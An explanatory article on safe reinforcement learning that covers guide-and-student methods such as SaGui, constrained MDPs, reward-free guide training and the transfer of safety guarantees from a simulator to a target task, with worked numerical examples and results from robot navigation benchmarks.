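# Guide and student policies in safe reinforcement learning: from a simulator to a new task

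## Learning a new task without unsafe trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback on them. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training gradually changes the policy to improve the feedback. The agent learns partly by making mistakes, because an agent that has never hit an obstacle has no data about what happens when it does. A collision is harmless in a simulator, but with a physical robot it can break the machine or injure someone nearby.

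Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep unsafe events rare. One approach uses two policies, a guide and a student. Engineers train the guide to behave safely in a simulator or laboratory. The guide then takes over or shares control while the student learns the new task.

Training entirely in simulation would avoid the problem, but accurate simulators are hard to build. For this reason, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world. Their example of something hard to simulate was interaction between people and AI systems. Errors in real-world training can have physical consequences. When Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a small four-legged robot to walk without a simulator, each reset after a fall took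 more than twelve seconds, longer than a whole trial, and repeated falls could damage the motors.

### Reward, cost and budget

After every step, the agent receives a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which is usually 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for unsafe steps, but *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) notes that choosing penalties that produce the right behaviour takes a lot of engineering effort. With a separate cost signal, the designer only has to set the cost budget d, the amount of cost that is acceptable.

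The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c, the budget d and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The objective is to find the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over many episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), and t counts the steps. The discount γ makes later steps count less. At γ = 0.99, a cost a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as the same cost now. With γ = 1, the constraint is that the average total cost per episode must not exceed d. A policy violates the constraint if its expected cost is above the budget d. A step with positive cost is called an unsafe step, and a policy can take some unsafe steps and still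 stay within the budget.

The agent starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. It must learn which states are dangerous, and the most direct way to do so is to visit them.

### The safety multiplier and SAC-λ

Most algorithms in this field turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a safety multiplier, β. The policy maximises reward minus β times cost, and the algorithm adjusts β as it goes:

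new β = old β + step size × (estimated cost − d)

Over budget, β rises and cost weighs more heavily; under budget, β falls. Take an invented task with a budget of 8 and two routes to a goal. The shortcut brings a return (total reward) of 10 at a cost of 12. The detour brings 6 at a cost of 2. With a step size of 0.03 and β starting at 0.20, the first updates run like this:

| β | Shortcut: 10 − 12β | Detour: 6 − 2β | Route chosen | Cost minus budget |
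|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7.60 | 5.60 | shortcut | +4 |
| 0.32 | 6.16 | 5.36 | shortcut | +4 |
| 0.44 | 4.72 | 5.12 | detour | −6 |
| 0.26 | 6.88 | 5.48 | shortcut | +4 |

The multiplier β overshoots and swings back. A real policy chooses with some randomness and changes in small steps, so it can settle between the extremes, near β = 0.4, where the two routes score the same. The best policy takes the shortcut in six episodes out of ten, for an average cost of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8, which is exactly the budget. Before reaching this policy, the agent has to take the shortcut several times, because β rises only when the cost exceeds the budget.

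Much of the guide-and-student work uses soft actor-critic with such a multiplier, abbreviated SAC-λ (λ is another common symbol for the multiplier). *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the original algorithm, which has no cost signal. The actor is the policy. A critic is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy exploring.

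Ha and colleagues added a critic for safety and a multiplier to balance it against reward. In the version common today the reward critic estimates future reward, the cost critic estimates future cost, and the actor shifts towards actions with a high value of the one minus β times the other. (Soft actor-critic already has a pair of reward critics, of which it uses the lower estimate to counter over-optimism. That pair has nothing to do with safety.)

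The algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state from each step in a replay buffer. It draws random batches from this buffer and uses each step many times. This reuse let Haarnoja and colleagues teach the same model of robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. On-policy methods, by contrast, need fresh data for nearly every update.

The buffer also lets a student learn from steps in which the guide was in control. To update the cost critic, the algorithm takes the cost recorded for a stored action and adds the discounted cost estimate for the action the current policy would take next. This calculation works even if a different policy chose the stored action. The policy that chooses the actions during learning is called the behaviour policy, and here it is a combination of guide and student. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and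 colleagues (2023) warn that the critics' estimates may diverge when the behaviour policy and the student differ too much, and they reweight the stored steps to counter this.

Without a guide, SAC-λ has no protection early in training. The cost critic starts with arbitrary estimates, the multiplier responds only to estimated cost above the limit, and the randomness bonus rewards varied actions before the critic's estimates are good enough to identify the dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

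### Three meanings of "safe"

A policy is *safe on average per episode* if its expected total cost is at most d, which is the criterion a CMDP uses. Individual steps can still be unsafe, and whole episodes can exceed the budget. In the two-route example, the best policy meets this criterion even though six in ten episodes have a cost of 12, above the budget of 8.

*Safe at every step* is a much stricter requirement, since it allows no unsafe steps. Shielding aims to meet it by having a checker block unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Zubia and colleagues chose the average-cost constraint instead because they think it gives a good trade-off between safety and performance. The difference between the two requirements can be hard to see in a method's description. Ha and colleagues, for example, limited the pitch of the robot's body to 15 degrees and its roll to 30 degrees at every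 timestep, but they required this only in expectation, so any single step could still exceed the limits. Their robot fell far less often, but the method didn't rule out falls.

*Safe at the end of training* describes only the finished policy. Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes under a cost budget of 8 per episode, and incurs a cost of 100 in each of the first 300 episodes and 5 in each of the rest. The final policy is within the budget, but the average cost over training is 33.5, about four times the budget. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons report only the return and cost of the final policy. The average cost over all of training would also capture the first 300 episodes.

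Guide-and-student methods mostly aim to keep the per-episode average within the budget from the first episode of the real task. The behaviour policy therefore has to meet the budget during learning, because its actions are the ones taken in the real task. The student may still be unsafe on its own even when its combination with the guide is safe.

### The guide and the student

*Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Yang, Simão and colleagues, introduced the scheme. The standard reference is the 2023 version, which the same five researchers presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). They call the method SaGui, for "safe guide". The simulator or laboratory is the source task, and the real task is the target task.

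1. Train the guide in the source task, where it receives the cost signal but no reward from the target task, to move around widely within a budget.
2. Transfer the guide to the target task. A state mapping removes from each new state whatever the guide never saw in training, so that the guide can act on the remainder.
3. Share control. The behaviour policy draws each action from either the guide or the student. In one variant the guide's share shrinks along a fixed handoff schedule. In the other the student starts every episode, and after the first unsafe step the guide takes over until the episode ends.
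4. Distil the guide into the student. The student earns a bonus for actions to which the guide would give high probability. The weight on the bonus is β, so the pull is strong while the student is over budget and weak once it is safe.
5. Hand over. The student, by now able to respect the budget and solve the task, acts alone.

In practice sharing control and distillation run side by side, and Yang and colleagues count three stages rather than five.

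Continuing to train the guide in the target task, without a student, can fail because the guide may not observe everything the task requires. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the guide observes its own position and the position of a threat, which is enough to learn to avoid the threat. The target task is to reach a goal, but the guide's policy has no input for the goal's position. Separating the guide from the student also lets engineers train the guide once and use it with many students, each with a different reward. Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their evaluation because, they argue, unsafe acts in the source task do no harm, so the cost and training steps they report cover only the target task.

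### The navigation tasks

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released to measure whether agents satisfy safety constraints while they train. Their example was a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. In the suite, a robot moves on a flat map and must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, which are dangerous areas, and vases, which are loose objects. The robot does not observe its own coordinates, but a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures along rays in many directions, gives it the relative positions of the things around it.

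Yang and colleagues built three tasks of increasing difficulty. In all three, episodes last at most 1,000 steps and the robot starts at a random position.

| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What else moves between episodes | Budget d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | point | 1 hazard | nothing | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | the goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | goal, hazards and vase | 25 |

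The reward is progress towards the goal plus a fixed bonus for arriving, and the cost is 1 for each unsafe step. The source task has no goal. The target task adds lidar readings for the goal, and the state mapping deletes them before passing the state to the guide.

Zubia and colleagues used a successor suite, *Safety Gymnasium*, with similar layouts and the same three budgets. Their point robot has two controls, throttle and steering, and its lidar has 16 rays that pass through objects, so one obstacle cannot hide another. They also changed the robot's mass and friction between source and target, because a real robot never matches its simulator exactly. In both sets of experiments, the "real world" is also a simulation, so unsafe steps count in the score but cause no physical harm.

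### Measuring what the guide contributes

Four measures compare learning with a guide to learning from scratch. *Safety jump-start* is the difference in cost at the beginning of training, and *time to safety* is how much sooner the agent becomes safe. *Return jump-start* is the gain in reward at the beginning, and *time to optimum* is how much sooner the agent reaches its best performance. Yang and colleagues introduced the two safety measures using sketches of learning curves, and Zubia and colleagues later defined them exactly.

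For the safety jump-start, take the cost of the first episode with the guide and the cost of the first episode from scratch. Replace either one by d if it is below d, so that being safer than the budget earns no extra credit. Then compute

(cost with guide − cost from scratch) / cost from scratch

and average over many runs. Lower is better. With a budget of 8, a cost of 400 from scratch and a guide that keeps the first episode within budget, the score is (8 − 400)/400 = −98%.

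A positive score means the guide made the first episode worse. Zubia and colleagues describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, but under their formula no score can reach that unless the budget is zero. The best possible score also depends on how badly the agent does from scratch. With a budget of 8 and a cost of 40 from scratch, a perfectly safe start scores (8 − 40)/40 = −80%. A large violation can still get a good score, since a guided cost of 100 against 400 from scratch gives −75%, although 100 is more than twelve times the budget. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the raw cost and the budget.

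Time to safety is the first episode from which the agent never exceeds the budget again. If an agent drops below the budget at episode 40, exceeds it at episode 60 and stays within it from episode 90 on, its time to safety is 90. A guided agent that is safe from episode 1 reaches safety 89 episodes sooner.

The return measures matter because a robot can avoid any safety cost in most of these tasks by standing still, which teaches a student nothing. Still, in their workshop paper, Yang and colleagues rank the safety measures above the return measures and would use return only to compare agents that have no violations. By that ranking, a guide fails if it lets the student exceed the cost budget while learning, even if it speeds up learning.

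## Training the guide before the task is known

A guide trained only on the cost signal gains nothing by moving. In the navigation tasks, a robot that starts on clear ground and stays there ends the episode with a cost of zero, the lowest possible. Such a guide would be safe but nearly useless, because its data would cover a single spot on the map for 1,000 steps, with no progress towards a goal and no evidence of what happens near a hazard.

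An agent usually learns to move by being rewarded for its task. At this stage, the engineers know which events are unsafe but do not yet know where the robot will have to go. Training without the target task's reward, called reward-free reinforcement learning, is meant to produce an agent that adapts quickly once the reward is known. Yang and colleagues combined it with a cost budget. They knew of only a few earlier attempts at the combination, all for problems with few enough states to list in a table or with a simple linear structure.

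### The entropy term and the distance bonus

SaGui trains its guide by setting the task reward to zero and rewarding entropy instead. The entropy of a policy in a given state, written H, is low if the policy nearly always picks the same action and high if it spreads its choices widely. The guide therefore learns to act as randomly as the budget allows.

Random actions may not take a robot far, though. Suppose a robot on a line moves 1 cm left or right at random. After 1,000 steps it has travelled 10 metres but is typically only about 32 cm from where it started (the square root of 1,000). A robot with momentum may do even worse, because random pushes forwards and backwards cancel before it picks up speed.

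So Yang and colleagues added a bonus equal to the distance between successive states:

bₜ = E[δ(f(sₜ), f(sₜ₊₁))]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and δ is a distance function in the ordinary sense: it is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct way. The function f picks out the part of the state in which movement should count, because distance in a long list of lidar readings means little. In the navigation experiments the bonus is simply how far the robot moved in that step. The robot doesn't observe its own coordinates, but a simulator can supply the figure. The guide's full problem is then to

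maximise E[Σ γᵗ (bₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where π is the guide's policy and α sets how much entropy counts against distance. Engineers fix α in advance for the guide. For the student, the algorithm adjusts α to maintain only a minimum of randomness, so the student can settle into nearly fixed behaviour while the guide stays varied.

The training loop is SAC-λ with distance in the place of reward:

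1. The guide observes the state and draws an action from its policy.
2. The simulator returns the next state and the cost, and the program computes the distance moved.
3. The program stores the state, action, distance, cost and next state in the replay buffer.
4. At regular intervals the program draws a random batch from the buffer and updates four things: the critic that predicts future distance and entropy, the critic that predicts future cost, the policy, and the safety multiplier β.

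Once the guide is within budget, β falls and distance matters more. If faster or wider movement brings more cost, the guide's cost will tend to end up near the budget rather than near zero. The bonus therefore uses up some of the safety margin that a motionless guide would have had, so the budget chosen for the simulator matters.

The bonus also has a gap, as an invented example shows. A robot moves 2 cm per step for 1,000 steps on a map divided into four quarters. The last column below is the entropy of the robot's time across the quarters. It is zero if the robot stays in one quarter and reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, if it divides its time evenly among all four.

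| Behaviour | Total distance bonus (metres) | Entropy of time spent in the four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Circles inside one quarter | 20 | 0 |
| Roams over all four quarters | 20 | 1.39 |

An agent earns the same bonus for circling as for roaming, and Yang and colleagues concede that the bonus does not explicitly promote exploration. They found that longer steps together with high policy entropy improved exploration considerably in practice.

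### The comparison with an entropy-only guide

To see what the distance bonus adds, Yang and colleagues trained a second guide, MaxEnt, on entropy and the cost constraint alone. They plotted the paths of both guides in the Static and Semi-Dynamic tasks, where the obstacles stay in the same places between episodes. Both guides were safe, but MaxEnt kept to a small part of the map, while the guide with the distance bonus covered much more of it. For the Dynamic task, where the layout changes every episode, they used videos to show the same pattern.

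The agent collected its data safely with either guide, but the student of the guide with the bonus needed fewer interactions to find a high-performing policy. This result matters most for the method, but the evidence for it is thin. The learning curves cover only the Static task, which has one hazard and a fixed goal, over ten random seeds. Yang and colleagues report neither the number of interactions saved nor a numerical measure of coverage. It is believable that the bonus helps the student learn faster, but the size of the effect on a harder task is unknown.

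*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bonus for automated lane changes on a highway. The guide learns in a simpler traffic simulator, where the only reward is the distance the car moves per step. The student is then penalised for collisions and rewarded for speed and for nearing the target lane. The bonus is neutral between goals on an open map, but it can favour one task over another elsewhere. On a highway, distance per step is just speed, so the guide already practises one of the three things that determine the student's reward.

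### Rewarding coverage directly

The last column of the table suggests a better objective, maximising the entropy of the states and actions the policy visits. Yang and colleagues left this for future work. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) study it under a cost limit in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. They describe earlier attempts at constrained entropy maximisation, including one by two of SaGui's designers, as heuristic because those methods have no proof that training converges to the best policy.

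Visit entropy cannot be split into a fixed reward per step, because the value of a visit depends on how often the policy already goes there. The method of Wolf and colleagues runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates how often it visits each state and action, and uses these estimates to assign each a temporary reward, which is higher for those rarely visited. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of any cost above the limit, makes an ordinary policy-gradient update, and repeats the cycle with fresh estimates.

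Wolf and colleagues' guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces, which is the one a guide needs. The closest earlier method, from 2025, guarantees only an average over all the policies produced during training. If half of those policies are 6 over the limit and half are 6 under it, the average meets the limit even though half the policies are unsafe. The earlier method uses a multiplier that rises and falls, as β does in SAC-λ, and in the experiments its policies oscillated around the limit. In a grid world, Wolf and colleagues checked the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training and found that 97% of theirs were no more than 0.1 over the limit, against 65% for the earlier method. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart within a bounded track, the figures were 97% and 70%. This matters for guide training because engineers freeze one policy and use it in the real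 task, and with an oscillating multiplier that policy's safety can depend on when they stop training.

The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the cart experiment. The number of episodes it requires grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the episodes by 64. Wolf and colleagues think the true requirement is smaller. They did not train students with the resulting policies, so it is still unknown whether a guide trained for even coverage works better than one trained with the distance bonus.

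In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) study how much exploration is enough when the reward is not yet known. Reward-free exploration must gather enough data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward announced later, while reward-agnostic exploration must do so only for rewards from a small, finite set. They prove a lower bound on the exploration needed in the reward-free case, which matches the best known method. Their setting has no cost constraint, and exploration produces data about the environment, whereas SaGui carries over a policy.

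### Why exploring helps the student more than caution

The student in SaGui learns partly from steps that the guide chose. If the guide never goes near the goal, those steps give the student's reward critic no information about it. Similarly, if the guide stays far from every hazard, the recorded costs are all zero, and the cost critic cannot learn where the danger begins. A guide that travels widely within a cost budget provides both kinds of information, and some of its unsafe steps are useful data.

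The guide should also be varied because the student is rewarded for imitating it. The student earns a bonus of β times the logarithm of the probability that the guide would have given to the student's action. Suppose that the student drives forward, β is 0.4, and the guide prefers to stand still, so it gives driving forward a probability of only 0.01. The bonus is then 0.4 × ln 0.01 ≈ −1.84 on every such step. With a varied guide that gives the action a probability of 0.2, the bonus is 0.4 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.64, a much smaller penalty. The motionless guide would push an unsafe student towards standing still, which lowers its safety cost but also stops it from learning the task.

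One objection to training the guide without reward is that exploration that ignores the reward earns little of it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to ActSafe, which explores without reward in the real task and may therefore perform poorly during exploration. SaGui does its reward-free training in the simulator, where poor performance does no harm. But whenever the guide has control in the real task, it still moves without information about where the goal is, so the argument for using it depends on the student needing it for only a short time.

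### Transferring exploration instead of a solution

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives some theoretical support for the idea that exploration carries over from a simulator better than a finished solution. The intuition is that exploring takes less precision than solving the task. A robot needs exact movements to push a puck to the edge of a table, but much looser ones to bump into the puck and find out how it slides. An inexact simulator may be good enough to teach the robot to bump the puck but not to push it to the edge.

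Wagenmaker and colleagues consider a simulator and a real system that differ only in their transition probabilities, by at most ε for any state, action and outcome. If engineers copy the simulator's best policy into the real system, it loses at most 2H²ε in reward, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With H = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. Reducing the error below roughly ε is much harder. If engineers vary the copied policy only with occasional random actions, the number of real episodes needed can grow as 2 to the power H.

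Their example resembles a combination lock. The simulator's best policy always chooses action 2, and the real system's best policy always chooses action 1. The two systems differ only in a state that the agent reaches by choosing action 1 at every step until nearly the end. With 20 steps, an agent choosing between the two actions at random reaches that state about once in 524,288 episodes, and an agent that mostly follows the simulator's policy reaches it even less often. A policy trained in the simulator to visit every state reaches it directly, because the simulator and the real system behave identically up to that point.

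The general method trains a set of exploring policies in the simulator, runs them in the real system, fits a new policy to the data, and keeps whichever does better in a real trial, the new policy or the simulator's. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real episodes then grows only polynomially with H. The assumptions are demanding:

- The simulator and the real system share the same states, actions, starting state and reward, and the reward is known.
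- The transition probabilities have a low-rank structure, meaning that a limited number of features of the state and action determine them.
- The gap ε is very small. With ten features, ten steps and two actions, the condition allows at most about two in a million, even if the simulator's states are as easy to reach as the mathematics permits.
- After each exploring policy has run for part of an episode, the agent picks its actions uniformly at random until the end.

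The bound on the number of episodes contains H¹⁶, which is larger than 2ᴴ until H passes 100. The theorem therefore describes how difficulty grows, but it can't be used to set the number of episodes for a real robot. Wagenmaker and colleagues ask whether the condition on ε is necessary.

The larger problem for a safe guide is that the theory includes no cost signal or budget. It also requires random actions. The same work proves that without them, exploring policies can miss the data needed to identify the best policy, but a safe guide is supposed to prevent random actions near hazards. The argument from precision is also weaker for safety than for exploration, because touching a puck tolerates error, while passing close to a hazard without entering it may take as much precision as the task itself.

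On a real robot arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues used 15 exploring policies, trained for 20 million simulator steps, to collect data for a student that had to push a puck to the edge of a surface. The student succeeded in all six runs, while copying the simulator's solution and continuing to train it failed in all six. However, unlike SaGui's guide, the exploring policies had information about the task, because their training reward combined the real task's reward with a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

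### Four kinds of guide

Guides differ most in what someone must know or build before the real task begins.

| Guide | What must exist beforehand | If the reward changes | Help with finding the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-agnostic explorer | A source task with the right costs and the same safety-related dynamics | Same guide | Covers ground without knowing the goal |
| Backup policy | A policy known to keep the real system safe, and a way to tell when to use it | Same guide | Little, if it only returns to safety |
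| Target-task expert | A policy that already performs the real task well and safely | New expert | Demonstrates the solution |
| Hand-written controller | Knowledge of the physics, and of the region where the rule works | Same guide, if the region still matters | Usually none |

Backup policies are the oldest of these in the safe exploration literature discussed here. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) pairs an exploration policy with a return policy. The method works out how the agent could get back, then looks for the best exploration that keeps the return possible. In its grid-world examples, a greedy explorer got stuck. The strictest safety setting kept the agent out of an area with much larger exploration bonuses, and a looser setting let it in. Recovery RL, a later method, also uses a separate policy for getting out of danger. Yang and colleagues point out that a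 student with only a recovery policy has to explore alone.

Wendl and colleagues assume a conservative backup policy that meets the cost budget under every version of the real dynamics consistent with prior knowledge, for instance the simulator's prediction plus or minus a known maximum error. With several further assumptions about the dynamics, they prove that every training episode is safe with high probability. SaGui requires less proof beforehand but gives a weaker assurance. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the student also practises in a learned model of the environment, and a practice run ends as soon as the backup would have to take over. The student then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have collected, which encourages it to look for safe behaviour that earns more.

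An expert on the target task is the most informative guide but the hardest to justify. Expert-guided policy optimization, which SaGui's designers used as a comparison, assumes a policy that already performs well on the target task. That policy must be able to observe the goal, and each new task requires a new expert. If such an expert existed for a robot entering an unfamiliar building, someone would already have solved the student's problem.

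A hand-written controller needs no training. For example, an engineer might write a rule that brakes when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. The rule is easy to inspect, but it depends on knowing the stopping distance on the actual floor. It also doesn't cover the rest of the map, so the student or another local guide has to take over once the robot is clear of the obstacle.

### The cost of training the guide

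Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their counts because unsafe acts in the source task are harmless and because one guide can serve many tasks, which makes the number of training steps per task negligible. A guide that takes a million steps to train adds 100,000 steps per student if it helps ten students, and 10,000 if it helps a hundred.

The arithmetic is right, but the published experiments don't test it. Each of the three navigation environments has its own obstacles and a single reward function, and one uses a different robot from the other two. No experiment uses one guide to train several students on different rewards. A guide also can't be reused on a robot with different controls, and a new kind of hazard can make its training irrelevant.

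Whether it matters that the count omits the guide's training steps depends on the resources those steps use. For a physical robot, a simulated step uses computing time, while a real step can break a motor, so adding the two together would be misleading. Using 20 million simulated steps to make a robot arm learn a task that otherwise failed six times out of six may be worthwhile. If the guide trains on real laboratory equipment, its mistakes wear out machines and take up staff time, so they belong in the count. The work of building the simulator and deciding which events it should mark as unsafe also belongs there, however few resources each step uses.

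Not counting the guide's training steps also hides the decision of when to stop training the guide and start training the student. Yang and colleagues raised this question in the workshop version of their paper but left it for later work. If the guide's steps aren't counted, there is never a reason to stop while the guide is still improving. Answering the question would require a curve of student performance against guide training steps, which neither version of the paper provides.

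## When the guide stays safe outside the simulator

Training shows only that the guide keeps within its cost budget in the source task. In the target task, the robot's state contains information that was absent from the guide's training, such as the position of the goal, and a real robot doesn't move exactly like a simulated one. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the extra information doesn't make the guide less safe. They assume that the robot moves the same way in both tasks, but Zubia and colleagues do not.

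### A robot whose guide cannot see the goal

In the navigation tasks, the state mapping deletes the lidar readings of the goal, so the guide receives only readings about the hazards, the vases and the robot's own motion.

Let Qᶜ(s, a) be the expected future cost if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The source and target tasks have the same actions. A guide that learned throttle and steering has no use on a robot with legs.
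- The source budget is no larger than the target budget. A guide trained to a budget of 5 can work in a task that allows 8, but not the other way round.
- The mapping merges two target states only if they have the same Qᶜ for every action and every policy.

Suppose a hazard is one metre ahead of the robot in two states, with the goal to the left in one and to the right in the other. The mapping removes the goal's position, so the guide receives the same input and behaves the same way in both. The goal's position does not affect how the robot moves or where the hazard is, so the expected future cost is also the same. A mapping that removed the speed readings would fail, because the guide could not distinguish a robot standing near the hazard from one racing towards it.

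The proof uses the condition on merged states only for the guide's policy, which cannot observe the goal's position, so the argument works for the navigation tasks. As stated, the condition applies to every policy, which is too strong even for this robot. A policy that drives straight at the goal could run through a hazard when the goal is on the left and meet none when it is on the right, so its future cost depends on the goal's position.

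### The lemma and the theorem

The lemma states that the guide's expected future cost from any target state equals its expected future cost from the corresponding source state. To prove it, Yang and colleagues define the source task in terms of the target task. For each source state, they take a weighted average of the costs and transition probabilities of all the target states that map to it. They then consider a hybrid process in which the robot takes T steps in the source task and continues in the target task.

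1. If T = 0, the robot spends the whole episode in the target task, so there is nothing to prove.
2. If T = 1, the future cost is a weighted average over the merged target states. These all have the same future cost, so the average equals that cost whatever the weights are.
3. For a larger T, the robot takes one step in the source task, whose cost and transitions are averages of those in the target task. What remains is the same process with T − 1 source steps, for which the equality already holds.

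By induction the equality holds for every T, and as T grows the hybrid process becomes the source task.

Step 2 relies on the condition on merged states. Suppose the mapping merged three equally weighted states with future costs of 3, 3 and 9. The future cost in the source task would be their average, 5, which meets a budget of 5, but the robot's future cost would be 9 in the third state.

The theorem follows in one line:

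cost in target task = cost in source task ≤ source budget ≤ target budget

The equality comes from the lemma, and the middle inequality is the premise that the guide is safe in the source task. The last inequality is the condition on the budgets.

Because the source task is an average of the target task, its safety-related dynamics are correct by definition. Engineers work in the opposite order, building the simulator before they work with the real system. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the cost function or in the robot's paths could make the source task's safety information useless.

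### Safe from every state, or safe on average?

The theorem applies only if Qᶜ(s, a) is within the budget for every state and action. This is much stricter than the constraint of a CMDP, which limits only the average cost from the usual starting positions. Suppose a robot is moving towards a hazard so fast that, whatever it does, it will spend the next 12 steps inside the hazard. With γ = 0.99, those steps have a discounted cost of about 11, so no guide can meet a budget of 5 from that state.

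In practice, Yang and colleagues train the guide to keep Qᶜ within the budget on average over the states in its replay buffer. These include more than the starting positions, such as states reached after an unsafe step, but the average can be within the budget while Qᶜ exceeds it in some states. If Qᶜ is 2 in nine-tenths of the stored states and 30 in the rest, the average is 4.8. With a budget of 5, this guide would satisfy the constraint that the safety multiplier enforces, although the theorem's premise fails in a tenth of the states.

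The lemma still gives a weaker guarantee without the strict premise. If a guide stays within budget on average from the usual starting positions in the source task, it has the same average cost in the target task, provided that it starts from matching positions and acts alone. The strict premise matters once a student has controlled the robot, because the student can bring the robot into states that the guide would have avoided.

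Even with the strict premise, the theorem covers only the guide's own actions. If the student causes one unsafe step before the guide takes over, and the guide then uses its full budget of 5, the undiscounted total is 6. A lower source budget would allow for that single step, but it would not limit what the student can do when it has control for longer.

### When the physics differs

Zubia and colleagues replace the single set of target dynamics with an uncertainty set of all the transition functions that the real system might follow. For example, the set could contain the dynamics for every combination of mass and friction within some range. They keep Yang and colleagues' conditions on actions, budgets and merged states. They also require the uncertainty set to be bounded, so that no two of its members are infinitely far apart, and the state mapping to preserve that boundedness.

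Their theorem states that there is a radius δ such that, if the guide is safe in the source task under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's, it is also safe in the target task under all dynamics in the uncertainty set. In the proof, δ is the largest distance between the simulator's dynamics and any possible target dynamics after the state mapping is applied. All the mapped dynamics are then within the region where the guide is safe, and the original lemma carries that safety over to the target task.

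A simplified example uses a single number, friction, in place of a whole transition function. The simulator has a friction of 1.0, and the real floors range from 0.7 to 1.1. The largest difference between the simulator and a real floor is 0.3, so δ is 0.3 and the guide must be safe from 0.7 to 1.3, even though no real floor has a friction above 1.1. To calculate δ, however, an engineer must already know the friction of the most slippery floor.

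The main limitation of the theorem is that δ is unknown, because the target task is inaccessible while the guide trains. Knowing how much the possible targets differ from one another doesn't determine δ. An engineer might know that all the robots in a production run weigh the same to within a gram, while the simulator has their weight wrong by half. In that case, δ is large even though the uncertainty set is tiny.

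A guide that is safe throughout the radius may not exist if δ is large. Zubia and colleagues suggest looking for the largest radius at which one does exist, and they point out that in their tasks a robot can always avoid cost by standing still. A motionless guide satisfies the theorem but is useless. The theorem therefore supports making the guide safe under a wider range of dynamics, but it gives no way to determine when the range is wide enough.

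### Three ways to harden the guide

Zubia and colleagues disturb the guide during training because, they reason, an error in mass or friction affects the robot much as an unwanted push would. They tried three methods, each with an adjustable strength α.

- **Random action noise.** The robot carries out a blend of 1 − α parts of the guide's action and α parts of a random one. With α = 0.29, a full-throttle command of 1 and a random draw of −0.5 give a throttle of 0.71 − 0.145 = 0.565.
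- **Adversarial action noise.** The blend is the same, but a second policy chooses the disturbance, and its training maximises the cost.
- **Entropy.** The guide earns SaGui's entropy bonus with weight α, so it has to stay within budget while acting unpredictably.

Earlier theory links stronger disturbances to safety over a larger radius, but a formula connecting α to δ exists only in special cases. Zubia and colleagues therefore tested a range of strengths. The guides were safe in the undisturbed source task and travelled about equally far, except those with an entropy weight of 0.1 or more, which did not learn a proper policy.

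### The 64 combinations of mass and friction

Zubia and colleagues tested the robustness of each guide by running it in its own source task with altered physics. They used all 64 combinations of eight mass values and eight friction values, each evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. The table gives the expected cost in the worst combination for guides trained with random action noise.

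| Noise α | One hazard (budget 5) | Five hazards (budget 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

With one hazard, noise of 0.29 cut the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 3.2, but with eight hazards and eight vases, the same noise raised it from 536.9 to 859.0. The average over all 64 combinations also rose, from 89.3 to 168.2, so a single unusual combination doesn't explain the increase.

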